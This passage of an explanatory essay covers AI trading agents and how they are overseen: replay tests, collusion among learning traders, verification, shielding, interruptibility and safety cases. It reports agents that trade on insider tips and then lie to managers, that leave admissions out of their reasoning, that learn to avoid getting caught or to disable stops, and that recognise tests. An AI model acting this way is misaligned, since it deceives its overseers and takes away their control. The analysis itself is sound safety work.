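A firm can test whether a tip influenced its AI agent more easily than an investigator can test whether one influenced a human trader, provided the firm has saved the model version and everything the model read. The firm can replay the decision with and without the tip. If the agent buys in 60 of 100 replays with the tip and in five of 100 without it, the tip almost certainly influenced the trade. The method is too slow to use on every order and requires someone to identify the suspicious message, so it works best on trades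 that surveillance has already flagged.

Checking the agent's stated reason is less reliable. A program can recompute an indicator the agent cites, but an agent with many indicators can usually find one that supports its trade. If each of 20 independent indicators gives a buy signal on 10% of days, at least one does so on 88% of days. The check is stronger if the agent must always use the same few indicators.

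Questioning the agent is even less effective. Among those that had lied in their report, 96.5% of single agents and 99.8% of teams lied again when the manager asked directly. Reading the model's private reasoning would have exposed the Llama agent, but the results from *MemeEconomy* suggest that models may leave such admissions out of their reasoning under the same pressure that makes harm more likely.

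Training can reduce the behaviour without removing it. Onyame and colleagues first trained models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, then used a smaller, honesty-trained model to guide each model's choice of words as it wrote. Together, these steps cut persistent deception from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. At 15%, a team that received 20 insider tips a year would still make about three concealed trades on them.

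### How two traders can gain by holding back

Insider trading needs only one dishonest agent, while collusion can arise among algorithms that each try only to maximise their own profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth and learn how much of it to trade. They cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

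The traders' own orders move the price against them. Suppose an asset that normally costs $100 is worth $112 today, and every 1,000 shares the two traders buy raise the price by $1. The table uses the paper's formulas for competition and for a cartel.

| | Shares each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back, as in a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
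| One holds back, the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each can earn even more by cheating while the other holds back. If they traded only once, the arrangement should therefore collapse. In the simulations, it survived in two ways.

### Punishment triggered by prices

The traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error. Each trader keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value. After each trade, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate slightly towards the profit from that trade plus the discounted value of the next situation. It chooses many orders at random early on, then increasingly picks the order size with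 the highest estimate.

Cooperation develops in three steps:

1. While both traders are experimenting, large orders earn more on average, so both learn to trade aggressively.
2. As the experimenting stops, both keep placing large orders. The price moves a long way each time, and both learn that this situation brings low profits.
3. After a round in which the price moved only a little, a large order leads back to the low-profit situation, so its entry gradually falls. Once it is below the entry for a small order, both traders switch to small orders, which then prove more profitable.

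The traders still respond to a large price move with large orders, and this works as a punishment. In the example, cheating earns a trader an extra $2,250 once. If it leads to two similar rounds of ordinary competition, the trader loses $4,000 compared with holding back.

To confirm this, Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order for one round. In the next round, both traded aggressively and made less than usual. When the researchers hid the previous price from the traders, the collusion disappeared.

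With two traders and little random trading, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

### A shared learning bias

When other people's random orders largely determine the price, a trader cannot tell whether its rival has cheated, so the traders do not develop a way to punish cheating. They still hold back because of how they learn from bad luck.

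The algorithms tend to abandon large orders even when they are better on average, because large orders have the most variable results. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order just as random buying drives up the price, and it takes a heavy loss. It then gives large orders a low value and stops choosing them, so it rarely gets the further results that would show the loss was bad luck. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing the order until its average profit becomes clear.

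If all the traders have this bias, they place small orders and earn more than they would in competition. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order, it earned more and the other did not respond.

The type of collusion also depends on how many investors ignore news about the asset. In the model, these investors buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.

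| Market | What sustains the collusion |
|---|---|
| Little random trading, many investors who ignore news | Punishment triggered by prices |
| Much random trading, many investors who ignore news | Shared learning bias |
| Few investors who ignore news | Shared learning bias, whatever the amount of random trading |

When there are few such investors, the price depends mainly on what the market maker infers from orders. Informed traders must then hide their information among the random orders, which makes the price too noisy to reveal cheating.

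Both types make prices less informative. In the example, the price should reach $108 under competition but stops at $106, further from the true value of $112. The traders' extra profit comes from the investors who sell at $106. The simulated markets also became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more.

### Objections to the collusion result

Some critics object to the word "collusion." Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that it means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues explicitly rule out. They also discuss an alternative definition, which requires only that rewards and punishments keep prices away from the competitive level. The first mechanism fits that definition, but the second does not, because nobody punishes a trader who deviates. The second is closer to a shared mistake that happens to be profitable, though other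 investors lose money in both cases.

The simulations also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years at one round per second during US trading hours. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation instead, but *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that experimenting there costs nothing and that the algorithm will probably face different rivals once it is in use.

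Newer algorithms weaken the objection about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more advanced learning method could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-time price cut unprofitable. However, Frick studied two identical sellers setting product prices with no randomness in demand, and financial markets are much noisier.

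It is also unclear whether the shared bias would last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that in some price-setting games, Q-learners that ignore past prices should eventually compete if they experiment enough, though this can take an extremely long time. In noisy markets, a trader has a reason to improve its algorithm, because a more accurate learner can profit from a rival that holds back. However, when Dou and colleagues let the traders choose how accurately to learn, the traders tended to settle on less accurate settings that kept profits high for both.

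The simulated traders are much simpler than real ones. They know the asset's exact value, remember only one previous round and all use the same algorithm, and the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers trained with deep learning kept the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level. That work makes it less likely that the result is specific to simple Q-learning, but none of this evidence shows that trading firms' algorithms collude today.

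### Why limits would allow collusion

Collusion moves most of the usual readings further from the limits that would stop trading. In the example, each trader buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, so a limit on order size is less likely to block the order. Profits rise, so a loss or drawdown limit is less likely to trigger. The price moves by $6 instead of $8, so a volatility halt is also less likely. Even during a punishment, order sizes may rise only to their normal competitive level.

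A regulator could look for unusually high profits as a sign of collusion, but it would need to know what the traders would earn under competition. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of language-model traders do not reliably reach the competitive price, so a price above it does not prove collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) concludes that high profits are not enough to establish collusion and that investigators need several criteria.

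In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an overseer scored the messages between sellers for signs of collusion. This kind of monitoring would not have worked on the traders in Dou's simulations, because they sent no messages.

A more direct test is to force one trader to deviate and check whether the other retaliates. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes similar tests in product pricing, in which researchers force one seller to cut its price. Such tests can reveal punishment but miss the shared bias, because a trader with that bias does not respond to the deviation. To find the bias, a firm can test whether larger orders would earn more on average. Both tests are most informative when run against the rival's actual algorithm, which a firm will rarely have.

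A regulator could search real trading data for bursts of aggressive orders after unexpected price moves. Ordinary momentum traders also trade more after such moves, so this test could produce many false alarms.

### Training against a fixed limit

A limit can also affect what a model learns. If a developer rewards a model for profit and penalises it for crossing a limit, training favours strategies that rarely cross it but may lose much more when they do.

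Suppose a developer stops each simulated year when the drawdown passes 10% and scores that year as −20%, whatever the actual loss. The table compares two strategies.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10% gain | 10% gain |
| Bad year | 11% loss, one year in ten | Loses everything, one year in 20 |
| Average training score | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Actual average return | 7.9% | 4.5% |

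Training would favour B because it crosses the limit half as often and the score doesn't depend on how far losses exceed the limit. In use, B would look safer for years. If its loss came in a single price jump, the drawdown halt would trigger only after the loss. An agent that sells options without buying others to limit its losses can produce returns like B's.

Scoring the actual loss would fix this example if the training data contained enough bad years. With ten years of data, B has a 60% chance of having no bad years, in which case it appears to earn a steady 10%.

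In Dou's simulations, one heavy loss could make the learning algorithms avoid a good strategy for a long time, so reinforcement learning does not always favour hidden risk. The danger is greatest when the training data leave out rare heavy losses or the scoring hides their size.

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England gave the more worrying example of a model that might learn to amplify shocks because it profits from market instability. This tendency could stay hidden on normal days. The example was a thought experiment, so it does not show how often training produces such models.

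A developer can reduce the problem by scoring the full loss, adding invented crashes to the training data and limiting the worst possible loss on the positions held. Hall also recommended stress-testing models for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks and training them to follow market rules. He warned that a model might instead learn to avoid getting caught. The insider-trading scenario can help check for this because it includes both high and low risks of detection. A model that refuses the trade only when the risk is high has probably learned to avoid getting caught.

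## What a guarantee about the model would show

An agent can trade on a tip about a merger while staying within every limit on its orders. To rule out such a trade, its owner would need a guarantee about the model itself. Researchers and developers have tried to provide one, or something close to it, through formal verification, shielding, safe interruptibility and safety cases.

### Two kinds of claim

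A stop condition triggers a set action when a quantity crosses a set value. In the $100,000 account, for example, code blocks any order worth more than $20,000. The rule works the same way whatever generates the orders, so the owner can learn nothing about the model from it.

A model guarantee is a claim about one model *M* and a stated set of inputs *D*:

for every input *w* in *D*, the output *M*(*w*) has property *R*

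*D* might be every unconfirmed headline about a company in the portfolio, and *R* might be "sells no more than 50 shares". A single headline that makes the model sell 51 shares would disprove the claim. Even if the claim is true, it does not cover what the model does when prices fall.

Choosing *R* is difficult. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it can be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. It is easy to define when a list is sorted correctly, but a sale that looks wrong today may look right next week. Narrower properties are easier to define. For insider trading, *R* could require the same order for any two inputs that differ only in the tip. Replaying one decision with and without the tip tests this for one case, whereas a guarantee would cover every decision in *D*.

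### Proofs about trading venues

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property in every possible run. It suits exchanges and other trading venues because their rules are written down.

In January 2015 the Swiss bank UBS settled with the SEC for $14 million over its dark pool, a private venue that does not display orders. The venue had accepted prices in fractions of a cent, which can move an order up the queue for almost no improvement in price. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, translated the bank's public description of the venue into about 800 lines of code for Imandra, their company's verification software. One property they set out to prove was that no order at a forbidden price remains in the order book, whatever state the venue starts in and whatever messages arrive. A proof would cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can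 do.

When a property is false, Imandra can produce a counterexample. It rejected the venue's rule for ranking orders within two seconds, then gave an example with three orders at the same price:

1. Order 1 ranked above Order 2. They arrived at the same time, but Order 2 was conditional, meaning that its owner still had to confirm it.
2. Order 2 ranked above Order 3. Both were conditional, and the rules ranked such orders by size before time.
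3. Order 1 did not rank above Order 3, because Order 3 had arrived earlier.

No consistent queue can satisfy all three, and the flaw would be very hard to find in records of past trades.

Ignatovich and Passmore checked the bank's description, not its running software, which they had not seen. Their study was also a company's competition entry and promoted that company's product. In *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, Passmore (2024) proposes to close the gap between design and software by generating tests from the verified design and auditing real trades for differences from it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which examines whether language models can fix software with machine-checked proofs, has a similar gap and relies on tests and audits to link the verified program to the one that runs.

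The property itself can also be wrong. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, Passmore (2017) tried to prove that a customer's identity does not affect prices on the SIX Swiss Exchange. A counterexample disproved his first version of the property, and he could prove only a revised one. Like the property for insider trading, his compares two situations that differ in a single respect.

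Passmore describes a stack of financial algorithms with venues at the bottom and order routers and trading algorithms above them. In 2017 his own work was still on venues. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020) explains that venues come first because, if their matching rules are flawed, "all bets are off" for everything above. Even at this level, *Double Auctions* (2024) needed about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of code to verify its matching algorithms.

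Language models are making formal proofs easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the best models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. A model can propose a proof and a conventional program can check it, so a wrong proof only wastes time. A wrong specification is more dangerous. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have valid syntax but often have the wrong meaning. If software translated "never lose more than 5% in a day" as a 5% limit on each trade, the account could still lose 20% in a day despite a valid proof.

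### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network has no rulebook to translate, but software can analyse its arithmetic. Suppose a tiny network reads a stock's latest price change *x*, in per cent, and buys this many shares:

100 × max(0, *x*) + 100 × max(0, −*x*)

The owner wants proof that the model never buys more than 150 shares when *x* is between −1 and 1. A verifier first finds the maximum of each term separately. Each can reach 100, so this shows only that the total is at most 200, which doesn't prove the property. The verifier then splits the range at zero. On either side, one term is always zero, so the total is at most 100 and the property holds.

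Each "max" can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 of them could need about 10¹⁵. The tool α,β-CROWN reduces the number of cases by calculating tighter bounds before and during the splitting. It won the 2025 edition of an annual competition for such tools, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still calls neural-network verification an open problem. Because a false proof is worse than no proof, tools in the competition earned 10 points for a correct answer, 0 if they ran out of time and −150 for a wrong answer.

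*Vancomycert* (2026), which presents a drug delivery system built around a verified network, reports that the verifier Marabou can handle networks of up to 68 million nodes. The paper also warns that a bug in the verifier could invalidate a proof, and that not every system has a suitable property that such verifiers can check.

The number of possible inputs makes a language model even harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token headlines. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs with more structure.

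An owner could use a headline template with 500 companies, 20 kinds of event and nine price changes, which gives 90,000 possible inputs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a program can test them all and guarantee how the model will respond to each. The guarantee would cover only that version of the model and those exact inputs, so it wouldn't cover a reworded headline.

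Another approach is to limit how much a small change in the input can affect the output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this is a poor fit for language models. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the overall limit is a factor of about a billion, which is too loose to be useful. A much tighter limit would keep the model from making sharp distinctions it needs to make. For example, adding "not" to a headline about an SEC investigation is a small change that should reverse the model's decision.

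### Shielding

A shield is a filter around a learning agent, and the proof applies to the filter rather than the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and an abstraction, a simplified description of the environment that must allow for everything the real environment can do. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

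The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres flow in each second when the valve is open, the outflow can be zero, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add six litres. The software finds such rules by treating the environment as an opponent that makes the worst possible move and keeping only the actions that are safe even then.

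A drawdown halt reacts to a loss, whereas a shield for a trading account would have to act before one. Suppose the owner of the $100,000 account wants its equity never to fall below $90,000. If the price can fall by at most a fraction *g* between one chance to sell and the next, then

largest safe position = (equity − $90,000) / *g*

If *g* is 10%, the account can hold $100,000 of shares. After a 5% fall, its equity is $95,000 and the limit drops to $50,000, so the shield sells $45,000 of its $95,000 of shares. As long as the assumption about *g* holds, the account cannot fall below $90,000, ignoring fees.

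Nothing limits how far a price can fall in the way that pipes limit the flow into a tank. In January 2015 the euro lost at least 25% against the Swiss franc before buyers returned. An exchange's daily price limit doesn't cap the total loss, because a holder may be unable to sell once the price reaches it. If the price fell by a 9.5% limit five days in a row, a holder who couldn't sell would lose 39%.

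A shield's own sales can also move the price. A shield that sells $45,000 of shares after a 5% fall is doing what portfolio insurance programs did in 1987. If many accounts assume the same *g*, their combined sales can push the price beyond it. For shares paid for in full, only a *g* of 100% is certain to hold, which limits the position to $10,000 and makes the shield an ordinary position limit. For a bet on a falling price, no value of *g* is safe, because a price can rise without limit.

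If the environment does something outside the abstraction, Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts it as a win for the shield. The proof remains valid but no longer guarantees the account's safety. The proof also does not show that the agent has learned to act safely. In one version, the agent receives the safe action's reward for the unsafe action it chose, so it may keep choosing unsafe actions, and the shield has to stay on after training.

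An agent may fail to complete a task safely even when its unsafe actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a test of tool-using agents in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when it bought shares without making the matching sale.

### Safe interruptibility

A learning agent might also learn to avoid its own stop. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed that some learning methods give an agent no reason to avoid or seek interruption. The paper is part of research on corrigibility, or how to build agents that do not resist correction.

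Suppose an agent chooses between a volatile strategy worth $1,000 per trade and a quiet one worth $600. Half the time, an operator interrupts the volatile trade and forces the agent to close it for nothing. What the agent learns depends on how it estimates the value of opening the volatile trade:

- Sarsa, a common learning method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including forced ones. Its estimate is $500, so the agent switches to the quiet strategy.
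- Q-learning, the method in Dou and colleagues' simulations, uses the best action available next, even if the operator prevented it. Its estimate stays at $1,000, so interruptions do not change the agent's preference.

The incentive that leads an agent to switch to the quiet strategy could also lead it to hide its risks from the operator or disable the stop. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one the agent would have chosen itself.

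Their proofs for both methods rest on conditions that trading does not meet:

- The agent must be able to reach every situation from every other one. An account that has lost everything cannot return to its earlier state.
- It must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The result describes where learning ends up, not how the agent behaves along the way.
- The environment must follow fixed probabilities. In a market, other traders adapt.
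- Interruptions must sometimes fail, so the agent can keep exploring. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of failure after *t* steps is 1/ln *t*, which is still 7% after a million steps. A smaller chance also works but slows exploration.

They also assume that the reward describes the task correctly. An agent that earns its reward by trading on inside information could be safely interruptible and still make those trades whenever nobody interrupts it.

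Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their approach extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's decision rule directly. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. A trained model can also work around a stop without further learning, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with Nof1's limit on "hold" decisions.

Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. An agent should prepare for a market's daily close instead of acting as if it will never happen.

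### Evaluations and safety cases

Developers of the most capable models rely heavily on evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that include tests during training and both before and after deployment. The tests aim to bring out a model's full capabilities, and the policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. A trading firm also needs to know how a model will respond to an ordinary prompt, which a capability test does not show.

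Such results can be combined into a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This allows some failures, so it is a weaker claim than a guarantee for every input.

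According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers catastrophic and systemic risks as defined in California and EU law. Neither commitment is a claim that a model will trade safely in a particular account, so a trading firm would have to make that case itself.

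Test results are evidence, but not proof, because they cover only a sample of inputs. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that makes 180 decisions a month would fail about once every two months. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but markets change, and an attacker can choose the headline most likely to cause a failure. A model may also recognise a test, as Gemini seemed to do when the fake Associated Press tweet included Barack Obama's name.

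| Approach | What the claim is about | Main assumptions | What breaks it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop | Orders or the account | The code sees every order and has correct data | Missing data, a route around the check, a price jump | The owner, broker or exchange, with test orders |
| Formal verification | A program or model on every input in a set | The property is right, and the verified version is the one in use | An input outside the set, a software or model update | Specialists with the program or model and the proof |
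| Shielding | The actions that pass the filter | The abstraction covers everything the market can do | A larger price move than the abstraction allows | Specialists can check the proof, but nobody can prove the market assumption |
| Safe interruptibility | How interruptions affect what an agent learns | Reversible situations, endless exploration, a correct reward | Ruinous losses, adapting rivals, an unsuitable learning method | Specialists who know the training method |
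| Evaluations and safety cases | Whether the risk is acceptable in a given context | The tests resemble real use | New inputs, a model that recognises the tests | The developer, and outsiders with enough access |

### Outside limits or claims about the model

The case for limits outside the model is that nobody has to understand the model. If a supplier replaces the model overnight, the $20,000 order limit still applies, whereas a proof or test results cover only the old version. The code that checks the limit may also be only a few lines long, which makes it far easier to verify formally than the model. And because the limit does not depend on how the model behaves, it works even if the model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

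Critics can reply that such limits bound some outcomes without fixing the cause. Even with a daily loss limit that works perfectly, a faulty model that loses 5% every day and restarts each morning would lose half the account in 14 trading days. A drawdown halt would end this sooner, but the fault would still be there when trading resumed. A loss limit also depends on finding buyers near the threshold, and a limit on order size can't detect insider trading or collusion.

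Much of the disagreement depends on whether code can measure the harm before an order is sent. Code can measure an order's size or the maximum loss on some options positions, but not whether the model bought because of a tip. A guarantee about the model could in principle rule out such a purchase, but no current method provides one for a large language model that accepts unrestricted text. For now, owners who want to address the cause of such trades have to rely mainly on testing and training.

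An owner can get part of the benefit of a guarantee by restricting the model's outputs. In alpaca-options-agent, for example, the model can only accept or decline a trade that code has already checked. Either answer keeps trading within the limits, whatever the input, and showing this requires no analysis of the model. But the model could still accept a trade because of a merger tip it had seen.
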